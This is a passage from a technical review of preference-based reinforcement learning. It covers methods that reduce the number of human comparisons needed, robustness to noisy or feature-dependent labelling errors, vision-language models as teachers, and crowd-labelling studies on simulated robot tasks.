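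The second is cropping, in which the program cuts a shorter piece out of each segment in a pair and keeps the original label. This assumes that a teacher who prefers one clip would usually also prefer a slightly shifted or shortened version of it. Both pieces have the same length because the reward model adds up rewards over time.

Labels from the reward model contain no new information about what the teacher wants, and they can reinforce mistakes the model is confident about. Their main effect is probably to make the model's judgements of similar clips more consistent. Performance fell when Park and colleagues lowered the threshold to 95%, and it fell slightly when they used seven extra pairs per real pair instead of four.

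On the window task, SURF matched SAC with 400 comparisons, while PEBBLE remained far behind with as many. Park and colleagues concluded that SURF needed about one-sixth as many comparisons as PEBBLE, which had used 2,500 in its original tests. But 2,500 was the smallest budget Lee and colleagues listed for any arm task, so PEBBLE might have succeeded with fewer. On Walker, SURF helped at every budget from 50 to 400 comparisons, and most at 50 and 100.

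Sorting segments into a list is another way to get more pairs per answer. With the binary search from *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, sorting 100 segments takes at most 573 answers, close to the theoretical minimum of 525. The list then provides 4,950 labelled pairs, or almost nine per answer. The saving in answers is less than ninefold, because a reward model gives every segment a single number and would order many of these pairs correctly without their labels. The method also works best with an error-free teacher, because the sorting then contains no mistakes.

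### Learning from experience that nobody has judged

An agent produces much more experience than a teacher can judge. On Walker, PEBBLE's agent took about 140 steps for every comparison. Two other methods from 2022 make use of this.

RUNE, the method in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trains several reward models and gives the agent a bonus for actions on which their outputs vary most. RUNE uses this variation to guide the agent's actions as well as to choose questions, so later clips show behaviour whose reward is uncertain.

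REED, from *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trains part of the reward network before each round of questions to predict what follows from each state and action, using all the steps recorded since the last update. A simple final layer then turns that part's output into a reward, so the comparisons no longer have to teach the network which states are similar. A follow-up, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), reports that REED gave the most consistent large gains among the extensions it compared, especially when feedback was scarce.

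### Starting from a rough reward

All these methods begin with no idea of the goal, although a designer can usually write down a rough version of it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep such a rough reward fixed and use the comparisons only to learn a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

Here r⁰ is the rough reward, called the prior, and r′ is the correction, a neural network trained on comparisons in the usual way. The correction always lies between −1 and 1, so the prior has to be on a similar scale. Otherwise, no number of comparisons could overturn it.

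They tried three kinds of prior on the arm tasks. One was a hand-written formula that rewards the robot for bringing its hand close to the object and the object close to the goal. Another was code that GPT-5 wrote from a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without the task reward. The third was a reward inferred from 50 demonstrations.

A simpler approach is to train a reward model on demonstrations and then continue training it on comparisons. On the button task, this stalled at a 20% success rate, while adding a learned correction to the same demonstration reward raised success to 100%. Cao and colleagues found that the training signal fell to almost zero when they switched from demonstrations to comparisons.

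With full budgets of 500 to 10,000 comparisons, the residual models generally learned faster than PEBBLE on eight tasks. Their need for fewer comparisons is clearest in a test on Meta-World tasks that cut feedback from 50 comparisons per 5,000 steps to 5, or from 5,000 to 500 over a whole run. PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while residual models with the hand-written and GPT-5 priors stayed at 85% or more. The demonstration prior did worse with so little feedback, because the demonstrations covered only a small part of what the robot might do.

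Part of this advantage comes from the benchmark. The hidden task rewards for the arm are built largely from distances between hand, object and goal, so the hand-written priors already contain much of what would otherwise have to be learned from comparisons. The priors were still incomplete, since agents trained on them alone succeeded at most 60% of the time. In versions of the tasks where the robot has only camera images, the priors could not use the object's current position. Agents trained on them alone almost never succeeded, but adding the correction solved both tasks.

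The agent still learned when the prior was bad, though sometimes more slowly. GPT-5's reward for Walker added up scores for speed, posture and height, so a robot that stood still could get half the maximum reward. The agent still learned to walk, but more slowly than with a hand-written prior that only rewarded staying upright. Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of the hand-written prior for the arm, so that it rewarded moving away from the goal. The agent still reached 100% success on the button task, because the correction network receives the prior's value as an input and can learn that lower is better. But on a door-unlocking task, the agent learned more slowly with the reversed prior than with PEBBLE.

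A small test replaced the program with five volunteers, who answered 400 questions about the window task, 20 at a time. The agent with a prior for moving its hand towards the object learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. But the interface displayed each segment's total task reward above the clip to help with doubtful cases, and the volunteers were asked to avoid ties. The test therefore shows that the method can work with some human inconsistency, but it gives little evidence of how people would do without seeing a score.

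### Comparisons and environment steps

The table below lists the results that are easiest to compare. "Matches" means the agent did about as well as one trained on the task reward with the same kind of algorithm.

| Method | Task | Comparisons | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method, updated | Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped | Up to 2,100 | Falls short | Lee and colleagues |
| PEBBLE | Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped | 1,400 | Matches | Lee and colleagues |
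| PEBBLE | Opening a window | 2,500 | Matches | Park and colleagues |
| PEBBLE | Opening a window | 400 | Falls far short | Park and colleagues |
| SURF | Opening a window | 400 | Matches | Park and colleagues |
| SURF | Walker, from images | 200 | Matches | Park and colleagues |
| PEBBLE | Meta-World, reduced feedback | 500 | Under 60% success | Cao and colleagues |
| Residual model, hand-written or GPT-5 prior | Meta-World, reduced feedback | 500 | At least 85% success | Cao and colleagues |

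Saving comparisons is different from saving environment steps, which are the actions an agent takes while it practises. Comparisons take a teacher's time, while steps take computing time in a simulator and cause wear on a physical robot. PEBBLE's early exploration uses 10,000 steps to make the first comparisons more useful. Its rescoring mainly saves steps, since the agent can learn from each step many times. SURF gets more from the same comparisons without extra steps.

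Residual models save both comparisons and training steps. The reduced-feedback test shows the saving in comparisons, because it used fewer questions over the same length of training. The saving in steps appears in another experiment, in which Cao and colleagues trained policies in simulation, with a program as the teacher, and tested them on a real Franka Panda robot arm. On a task of grasping a cube and moving it to a target, the residual model succeeded in 85% of trials after 600,000 simulated steps, while PEBBLE never succeeded, even after 800,000. On a simpler pushing task, the residual model's lead shrank from 20 percentage points at 600,000 steps to 5 at 800,000, so there the prior mostly sped up learning. The teacher answered 50 questions every 5,000 steps, so an agent that learned sooner also needed fewer answers.

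### Choosing questions, or drawing them at random

Another way to save comparisons is to choose more informative pairs. PEBBLE's usual rule picks the pairs with the highest entropy, where the predicted chance of each answer is closest to 50%. Lee and colleagues found that this rule and the disagreement rule of Christiano and colleagues both beat random choice on Quadruped and generally on the harder arm tasks. The two rules made little difference on Walker, Cheetah and the easier arm tasks. B-Pref, a later benchmark, compared more such rules.

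A more principled rule maximises *information gain*, the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward model. With several plausible reward models θ and an answer y, it equals

$$H(y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y \mid \theta)\big]$$

where H is entropy in bits. The first term is the uncertainty of the models' averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of each model taken separately. In the earlier example of three models that give the first segment chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the averaged prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. The separate entropies average 0.65 bits, so the gain is 0.35 bits. If all three models say 0.5, the gain is zero, but the entropy rule would rate both pairs equally.

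Some of what information gain measures may not matter for behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that many rewards rank trajectories in the same order, so questions that only separate those rewards are wasted. Their rule picks questions whose answers should make the remaining plausible rewards agree most on something the designer cares about, such as the ranking of trajectories on the robot that will do the job. In one simulation, the program used comparisons of one robot arm's movements to learn where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, then applied the learned reward to a different arm. The new rule beat information gain there and in two other tests of transfer. About 95% of the simulated answers were correct.

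Computing information gain requires many plausible reward models, and training a separate neural network for each is slow. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid this by tracking uncertainty in only 200 directions, although the network has more than 4,000 parameters. Their method works as follows:

1. The program trains one network on eight starting comparisons and records how its parameters change.
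2. It finds the 200 directions that account for most of this change.
3. It keeps a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty for the position along these directions, and updates both after each new answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements.
4. It draws 100 plausible reward models from this estimate and asks the question with the highest information gain.

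Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 sets of recorded trajectories, including simulated walkers, a robot hand twirling a pen and a maze. Each method could use 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The simulated teacher contradicted the task reward on roughly 5–15% of pairs, so it was not quite error-free. Zhou and Biyik scored each method by how quickly its reward model improved at predicting 3,000 other comparisons. The table shows how much choosing questions by information gain, rather than at random, added to this score.

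| How the method represents uncertainty | Gain from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace inference | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| One network with parts switched off at random (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Curvature of the loss around the best fit (Laplace) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's parameters | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

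Choosing questions clearly helped three of the methods, but not dropout, and the small gain for subspace inference could be chance. With chosen questions, subspace inference beat the five networks by 0.05 but its own random version by only 0.01. Even with random questions, then, it was about 0.04 ahead of the five networks with chosen questions, so most of its advantage comes from how it learns from answers rather than from which questions it asks. With the disagreement and entropy rules, choosing questions did not beat random choice for subspace inference. Subspace inference was also about five times faster than the five networks.

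The results were worse when Zhou and Biyik used comparisons from crowd workers. No method predicted the workers' answers well, and selecting questions deliberately never worked better than selecting them at random. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a method designed for one teacher cannot represent. Carelessness could have had the same effect, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

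Better predictions did not lead to better behaviour either. Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the recorded trajectories with each learned reward, and the policies performed about equally well. They did as well as policies trained on the task reward or slightly worse. This may be partly because the reward sometimes has little effect on algorithms that learn from recorded data. If the recordings show mostly expert behaviour, for example, the policy can do well just by copying it.

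### What a perfect teacher hides

An error-free program can detect differences that no person would notice. If two segments have returns of 3.00 and 3.01, it always picks the second. A teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry formula picks the second 50.25% of the time, so that teacher's answer contains almost no information. Testing with the program therefore makes the entropy rule look better than it would with people, because the rule selects the pairs that the reward model scores closest together. The program also rarely declares a tie, because even two fallen robots differ slightly in return, and it reports that difference as a clear preference.

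Because the better segment wins every time, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula would push the learned reward gaps between segments towards infinity, so PEBBLE and SURF limit the reward for each step to between −1 and 1. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on this limit and does not measure how strongly a teacher prefers one segment to another.

Benchmark rewards also make the teacher unusually informative. Many give partial credit at every step, for example as the robot's hand approaches a button. For the arm tasks, Lee and colleagues used segments of only 10 steps, and the program could identify which of two failed attempts came slightly closer to success. Zhou and Biyik note that real robot data often record only whether a whole attempt succeeded. The program also answers its 50,000th question as accurately as its first.

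Finally, these experiments use the same task reward to answer the questions and to score the result, so they cannot detect when that reward is wrong. Lee and colleagues found that a Walker trained on its task reward could get the maximum score while walking on one leg. Cao and colleagues give an example in which most of their labellers preferred the segment with the lower return, since a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. An error-free simulated teacher would count that preference as a mistake.

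## Experiments with simulated teachers who make mistakes

Researchers can also program a simulated teacher to make mistakes, which lets them choose both the kind of error and how often it occurs. Most later work on wrong answers starts from the teachers that Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, designed for this purpose. One program produces all six. It picks the first segment with probability

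$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R_1-R_2)}}, \qquad R=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t$$

and then flips the answer with probability ε. Here H is the number of steps in a segment, rₜ is the task reward at step t, β is the steadiness parameter from earlier, and a γ below 1 makes early steps count less. Two thresholds decide when the program skips a pair or declares a tie. The oracle is the error-free teacher of the previous section, and each of the others changes one setting. The table uses the values in the official code for *B-Pref*.

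| Teacher | Setting changed | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None (β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0) | Always picks the segment with the higher return |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, on any pair |
| Skipping | Skip threshold of 0.1 | Gives no answer if both segments return less than 10% of the agent's current average |
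| Tie-giving | Tie threshold of 0.1 | Declares a tie if the returns differ by less than 10% of that average |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of each segment |

Both thresholds use the agent's average over a segment of the same length, so these teachers become more demanding as the agent improves. The short-sighted teacher gives about two-thirds of the weight to the last 10 steps of a 50-step segment.

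The mistaken teacher produces *uniform noise*, meaning every pair is equally likely to get a wrong answer. The stochastic teacher's overall noise rate depends on the scale of the task reward and on which pairs the program asks about.

Lee and colleagues trained agents on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each setting. Both PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic teachers. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 10% wrong answers reduced PEBBLE's performance by about a fifth.

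Skips and ties did no such damage, and on Quadruped they worked better than the oracle's answers. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, later ran PEBBLE with the same teachers and found a similar pattern:

| Teacher | PEBBLE's return on Walker | PEBBLE's return on Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 |
| Tie-giving | 931 | 743 |
| Skipping | 904 | 776 |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 |

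These are averages of five runs, and the Quadruped runs varied a lot (the standard deviation with the oracle was 194), so the exact order is uncertain. But ties could plausibly help, because the oracle's answers push the learned rewards of nearly equal segments apart. It is probably better to let people say that two clips are equally good than to make them guess.

### Better questions, other schedules and softer labels

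B-Pref also tested several ways of choosing questions for the teacher on Quadruped. The disagreement and entropy rules again beat random choice. Picking pairs that covered as many different situations as possible did not beat random choice and was slower. The teacher that could declare ties did so more often under the disagreement and entropy rules than under random choice, yet agents trained with those rules earned higher returns.

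The timing of the questions mattered little. Lee and colleagues kept the total number of questions fixed and either doubled the first batch and shrank the later ones, or halved the first batch and enlarged the later ones. With an error-free teacher, neither schedule gave a large gain over equal batches on most tasks.

They also tried *label smoothing*, which replaces the label (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05) so that the reward model never treats an answer as certain. It barely helped with the mistaken teacher on Walker. Christiano and colleagues used the same numbers to correct for careless answers, but applied the correction to the model's prediction, which almost cancels the effect of a mistake on an obvious pair. Smoothing the label reduces that effect only from 1.00 to 0.95.

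### Filtering out suspicious answers

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, is designed to find the wrong answers and remove or reverse them. It relies on the common observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. Early in training, an answer that strongly contradicts the reward model is therefore more likely than others to be wrong.

RIME measures the contradiction with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's answer and the reward model's prediction. For a clear preference, this is −ln q, where q is the probability that the reward model gave to the teacher's answer. The divergence is 0.69 if q is 50%, 2.3 if q is 10% and 6.9 if q is 0.1%.

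The program needs a cut-off for this number. Suppose every correct answer has a loss of at most ρ. The reward model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so it gives a wrong answer at most 1 − e^(−ρ). The divergence of a wrong answer is therefore at least

$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right)\approx -\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}$$

In practice, the program takes ρ to be the largest loss among the answers it kept at the last update. It also adds a margin of tolerance, because an agent that is learning keeps producing unfamiliar behaviour, and the model may predict correct answers about it badly. The margin is the standard deviation of the divergences, multiplied by a factor that falls from 3 to 1 during training. At each update of the reward model, the program does the following:

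1. It calculates the divergence for each stored answer.
2. It keeps the answers below the cut-off.
3. It flips the answers above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, to which the reward model gave a chance of less than one in a thousand.
4. It leaves out the answers in between.
5. It trains the reward model on the kept and flipped answers together.

For example, if ρ is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1, the cut-off starts at 5.35 and falls to 3.35. This means the program at first keeps any answer the model assigned a probability of at least 0.5%, and later only those with at least 3.5%.

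This filter only works if the reward model is already roughly right. If the model is wrong, the filter discards correct answers, and the model then trains on data that confirm its mistake. PEBBLE has another problem. It keeps the policy learned during exploration but resets the network that estimates future rewards. When the comparisons begin, a new reward model trained on a few noisy answers gives poor guidance, and the agent loses much of what it learned while exploring.

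RIME's *warm start* addresses both problems. During exploration, the program trains the reward model to predict the artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states, rescaled to between −1 and 1. When exploration ends, the program keeps the policy, the reward model and the network that estimates future rewards. The artificial reward contains no information about what the teacher wants, so the benefit comes from a smoother start and a less arbitrary reward model.

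Cheng and colleagues tested RIME at five noise rates up to 30%. The table shows results with 30% uniform noise, including those for two other remedies added to PEBBLE.

| Method | Walker, return | Quadruped, return | Button Press, success | Hammer, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE, dropping up to 30% of answers with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
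| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Dropping the answers with the highest loss did nearly as well as RIME on Quadruped and Button Press. On Walker, RIME's advantage came from combining its two parts. The warm start alone raised PEBBLE's return from 431 to 483 and the filter alone raised it to 457, while both together raised it to 741.

RIME also received more answers at high noise rates. The budgets doubled once the noise rate reached 20%, and on Hammer they quadrupled at 30%, from 20,000 comparisons to 80,000. When Cheng and colleagues held the budget fixed, raising the noise rate from 10% to 30% cut RIME's return on Walker from 909 to 493 and its success on Button Press from almost 100% to 39%. Doubling the budget brought these back to 741 and 80%. By the 1/(1−2e)² rule for a single pair, 30% noise requires four times as many answers as 10%, so a partial recovery from doubling the budget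 is about what one would expect.

Methods that learn more from each answer suffered most when answers were wrong. On Walker, the average return across the five noise rates was 838 for RIME, 692 for PEBBLE, 584 for RUNE and 211 for SURF. SURF trains on labels from its own reward model, so one wrong answer can lead to several wrong labels. On Cheetah, RIME and PEBBLE did equally well.

### Other ways to withstand wrong answers

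TREND, a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, replaces the single filter with three reward models. According to *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026), each model picks out the answers it judges to be clean and passes them to the others for training. In this scheme, known as co-teaching, one model may reject a wrong answer that another would accept. TREND withstood noise rates of up to 40%, but it needed demonstrations of the task, so part of its robustness may come from having learned roughly how to do the task before the first comparison. Li and colleagues could not test it on other kinds of noise because the code was not public.

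Xie and colleagues' method, hypothesis-space batch cutting, starts with every reward that the neural network could represent and removes those that conflict with the teacher's answers, without judging individual answers. In the simplest version, a reward stays only if it agrees with every answer, so a single wrong answer permanently removes the correct reward.

The robust version takes answers in batches, usually of ten, and counts each answer as a vote for the rewards that agree with it. The designer sets the maximum share of wrong answers to tolerate in a batch. If the limit is 20%, a reward needs eight votes out of ten to stay. The correct reward gets a vote from every correct answer, so it is never removed as long as no batch contains more than two errors.

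The guarantee applies to every batch, not to the average. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about 32% of batches of ten contain three or more errors. Setting the limit at 30% lowers the share of batches that exceed it to 12%, but each batch then rules out fewer reward functions, so the program will probably need more questions.

A neural network can represent far too many reward functions to list, so the program works with a sample of 16. It queries only pairs that split the sample with at least five on each side. The agent plans its actions in a simulator, using the average of the sampled rewards, instead of training a policy.

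Without errors, the method performed about as well as PEBBLE's way of learning rewards. With 30% errors, its return on Walker was 417, compared with 277 for PEBBLE's and 473 for planning with the task reward. On the task of swinging a pole upright, its return was 111, compared with 43 for PEBBLE's and 149 with the task reward. In these tests the limit equalled the true noise rate, which a designer would not normally know. On Walker with 20% errors, a limit of 30% did little harm, but a limit of zero made the results much worse. Xie and colleagues did not compare the method with RIME.

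Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, put all the preferred segments in one set and all the rejected ones in another, instead of keeping them in pairs. They train a network to summarise each set so that the two summaries are far apart, and reward new behaviour for its similarity to the summary of the preferred set. Each summary covers hundreds of segments, so one mislabelled segment has little influence on it. On fixed sets of human comparisons, the trained policies did about equally well with 0%, 10% and 20% random errors added, while some other methods lost up to 73% of their return on particular data sets. With 40% added errors, every method got worse.

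### Errors that depend on the pair

Almost all of these tests used uniform noise. But a person is more likely to misjudge two clips that look alike than a clip of a walking robot and a clip of a fallen one. Li and colleagues therefore studied *feature-dependent noise*, in which the chance of a wrong answer depends on the pair. Their noise function N(τ₁, τ₂) is the probability that the teacher gives the wrong answer about segments τ₁ and τ₂. Uniform noise is the special case in which N is constant.

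| Type of noise | Pairs that are most likely to get a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Similarity | Segments that are close to each other in their states and actions |
| Magnitude | Segments that differ greatly in the size of the forces on the joints, which can make movement look unstable |
| Margin | Segments to which the current reward model gives nearly equal returns |
| Hybrid | Segments that score high on a mix of margin and either similarity or magnitude |

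One formula for similarity noise is

$$N(\tau_1,\tau_2)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\lVert \tau_1-\tau_2\rVert^2}\right)$$

where the distance covers every number that describes the two segments. In a second version, a neural network first compresses each segment into a shorter list of numbers, and the distance is between these lists. Hybrid noise ranks the pairs by

$$\alpha\cdot\text{(similarity or magnitude score)}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{(uncertainty of the reward model)}$$

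With α = 0, this is pure margin noise. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5 for similarity hybrids. For magnitude hybrids, they tried several values and reported the best one for each task and noise rate, which makes these hybrids look somewhat more harmful than they would with a value fixed in advance.

They ran RIME, PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF with noise rates from 10% to 40%, five times per setting. The most striking results came from HalfCheetah, their name for the running task called Cheetah above. The table gives the final returns on that task with 40% noise.

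| Noise at 40% on HalfCheetah | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Similarity (plain distance) | 270 | 231 | 206 | 93 |
| Similarity (compressed) | 212 | 239 | 323 | 75 |
| Magnitude | 114 | 135 | 123 | 136 |
| Margin | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Distance hybrid | 0 | 280 | 240 | 73 |
| Compressed-distance hybrid | 251 | 344 | 156 | 119 |
| Magnitude hybrid | 79 | 56 | 119 | 96 |

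RIME had the highest return under uniform noise, the kind it was built for, but learned nothing under distance-hybrid noise at the same error rate. PEBBLE, which has no filter, did slightly better under distance-hybrid noise than under uniform noise. RIME's failure therefore seems to come from how its filter handles these errors, not from the errors alone. The comparison is inexact because margin and hybrid noise depend on each method's own reward model, so the mislabeled pairs differ between methods.

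Li and colleagues compared RIME's return under uniform noise with its return under eight other kinds, including an adversarial one. The return was lower under the other kind in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but only 11 of 32 on Walker. With 40% noise on Walker, RIME's return was 360 under plain-distance noise and only 120 under uniform noise. The standard deviations were often above 100, and all eight comparisons at a given rate use the same five uniform runs, so an unusually good or bad set of runs affects all eight. There is strong evidence that feature-dependent noise can be far worse than uniform noise, but only weak evidence that it usually is.

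Li and colleagues report that at least one of the other three methods beat RIME in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Their tables of final returns, which include uniform noise, give lower figures of 26, 16 and 9 out of 32 cases. If the four methods were equally good, RIME would be beaten 75% of the time. RIME still won most often across the three tasks combined, but a designer who expects errors like those in the HalfCheetah table would have done better with PEBBLE or RUNE.

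### Why the place of an error can matter more than the rate

Suppose that, in 100 pairs of segments, the returns differ by 0.1 in 20 pairs and by 5 in the other 80. A teacher who gets only the 20 close pairs wrong has a noise rate of 20%, and the mistakes add up to 2 units of return. A teacher who gets 20 random pairs wrong has the same noise rate but will, on average, get 4 close pairs and 16 others wrong, for a total of 80.4 units, about 40 times as much. Segments with similar states and actions usually have similar returns, which is probably why plain-distance noise did comparatively little harm on Walker.

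Margin noise is more dangerous, although it looks similar. It affects pairs that the reward model *predicts* to be close. Early in training, these include pairs with very different returns that the model has not yet learned to tell apart, so the teacher gives wrong answers where correct ones would help the model most. The affected pairs change as the model changes.

A filter like RIME's gives little protection here. If the reward model predicts 50% for each answer, the divergence is 0.69 whether the teacher is right or wrong, so the filter cannot separate correct answers from mistakes. In the earlier example, with a cut-off between 3.35 and 5.35, it would keep both. Uniform errors are easier to catch because many of them fall on pairs the model already predicts confidently and correctly.

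The adversarial noise flips the answers for which the wrong label is closest to the reward model's own prediction, so the filter would class these errors as correct. Generating this noise requires knowing the correct answers, and Li and colleagues used it only as a stress test. With 40% noise, RIME's return on HalfCheetah fell to 26. On Walker it was 217, well above the 120 under uniform noise, which suggests that other features of the task matter too.

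A designer who knows which pairs the teacher tends to misjudge can leave them out of training. Li and colleagues ranked the comparisons on Walker by how similar the two segments were and trained RIME only on the least similar ones. When they knew the noise rate and dropped that share of the comparisons, the agent did better than with RIME alone. When they treated the rate as unknown and dropped half, it still helped at noise rates of 30% and 40%. This method also discards correct answers, and a designer would need some evidence about the teacher's weaknesses before using it.

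### AI models as teachers

A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and produces text, can also answer comparisons. Nobody designs its errors, so they are a partial check on the invented errors of simulated teachers. Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They first prompted the model to describe two images and any differences that mattered for the goal. They then asked which image was closer to the goal and discarded uncertain answers.

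The two tasks were CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, and moving a football into a goal with a robot arm. For comparison, Li and colleagues also trained agents with uniform noise at the same rate. Higher returns are better, and CartPole returns are negative.

| Task and model | Share of wrong answers | Return with the model's answers | Return with uniform noise at the same rate |
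|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Football, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Football, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Football, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model was wrong on almost half the CartPole pairs, but the agent trained on its answers still learned the task fairly well. The agent trained with uniform noise at the same rate failed completely. By the rule for a single pair, uniform noise at 45.8% requires about 140 times as many answers as no noise. The model's errors did much less harm because most of them were on pairs of similar images, such as poles leaning slightly left and slightly right by nearly the same angle. It was usually right when one pole was clearly more upright, and those answers matter most for learning to balance.

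The other rows are less clear. With the two larger models on CartPole, uniform noise did less harm than the models' own errors. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so these differences could be due to chance. They conclude that errors from vision-language models resemble similarity noise, and the smallest model's CartPole result supports this.

Football was too hard for all three models, and none of the agents solved it. Some errors were again on similar images, but others came from missing an important detail. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal and partly hidden by it, but the model described the ball as out of view. An error like this is much more harmful than confusing two similar angles, because it teaches the agent that success is worse than failure. A person watching a short clip could easily make the same mistake.

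### Irrelevant inputs are a different problem

"Noise" can also mean irrelevant information in what the agent observes. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant numbers to the state until they made up 70% to 90% of it. The simulated teacher answered from the task reward, so its answers were correct.

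With a few hundred comparisons and many irrelevant inputs, some of those inputs will happen to be higher in the preferred segments, and the reward model can learn these chance patterns. R2N, a method from Muslimani and colleagues, starts by randomly removing a share of the reward model's input connections. During training, it regularly removes the weakest remaining connections and adds the same number elsewhere, choosing those that would reduce the error fastest. A similar procedure prunes the agent's own networks. On Walker, Cheetah and a humanoid standing task, adding R2N to PEBBLE sped up learning and raised the final return.

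R2N has no way to detect wrong answers, and RIME does nothing about irrelevant inputs. The two problems could easily occur together, for example in a household robot with many sensors and an inattentive owner, but these experiments test them separately.

### What invented errors leave out

These experiments define every noise rate relative to the task reward, which may not capture what a person wants. If a person's answer conflicts with the reward for this reason, a filter that flips it would replace their actual preference with the one implied by the reward, and the change would count as an improvement in simulation.

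The simulated teachers are also simpler than people. B-Pref changes one setting at a time to isolate its effect, while a person may at once be short-sighted, careless and reluctant to declare a tie. The mistaken teacher does not tire, learn from experience or repeat the same misunderstanding. Margin noise also depends on the reward model's predictions, which a human teacher never sees. People may still produce similar noise if they and the model find the same pairs hard, but that is an assumption. Li and colleagues call for studies of how often non-experts make each kind of error.

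One small test shows how much simulated answers can differ from human ones. Cheng and colleagues had five students with no background in robotics compare clips of a one-legged robot that was supposed to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward that experts had written for the task. An agent trained with RIME on only 100 answers still learned to do several backflips in a row. If every answer had been equally likely to be wrong, 100 answers would have carried about as much information as four correct ones. Either most of the students' errors were on pairs where the choice hardly mattered, or some of the answers that contradicted the reward were not errors.

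## Studies of the comparisons people actually give

The five students who judged backflips contradicted the experts' reward almost 40% of the time, but five people are too few to show whether they were careless, missed something or wanted a different kind of backflip. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test at Apple, with about 280,000 answers from 2,033 people in 46 countries.

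### A crowd and a program judge the same clips

Metcalf and colleagues used the two-legged Walker and three tasks: standing, walking and running. For each task, one agent learned from the crowd, a second from an error-free program that answered according to the task reward, and a third directly from the task reward. The questions came in ten rounds, the first after 10,000 steps and the last after 190,000. In each round, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips and could choose the first, the second, a tie or "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label. The researchers dropped the pairs that most people could not judge and trained the reward model on 100 of the rest, drawn at random. After the last round, the agents trained for another 310,000 steps without feedback.

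The first round allows the fairest comparison. The agents had only explored and had not yet learned anything about their tasks, so all the teachers judged the same clips. For 27 of the 200 pairs, the majority answer was "cannot tell". On the rest, the crowd's label matched the program's 58% to 75% of the time. The crowd sometimes labelled a pair a tie and the program never did, which lowers these figures.

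Metcalf and colleagues then trained agents for 20,000 steps on the first-round answers alone. The table gives each agent's *normalised return*, which is its return divided by that of the agent trained on the task reward.

| Task | Crowd's label matches program's | Normalised return, crowd as teacher | Normalised return, program as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walking | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
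| Running | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The crowd's answers led to higher returns than the program's on all three tasks, although returns were measured with the same task reward that the program used to answer. The running figures mean little, since even the agent trained on the task reward had probably learned little about running by then. For the other tasks, Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd's ties helped, as ties did for Quadruped in the B-Pref tests.

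With all ten rounds, the agents taught by the crowd and by the program did about equally well until the questions stopped. After that, the crowd's agents fell behind, as these averages of ten runs show:

| Training steps | Teacher | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to 190,000 | Program | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
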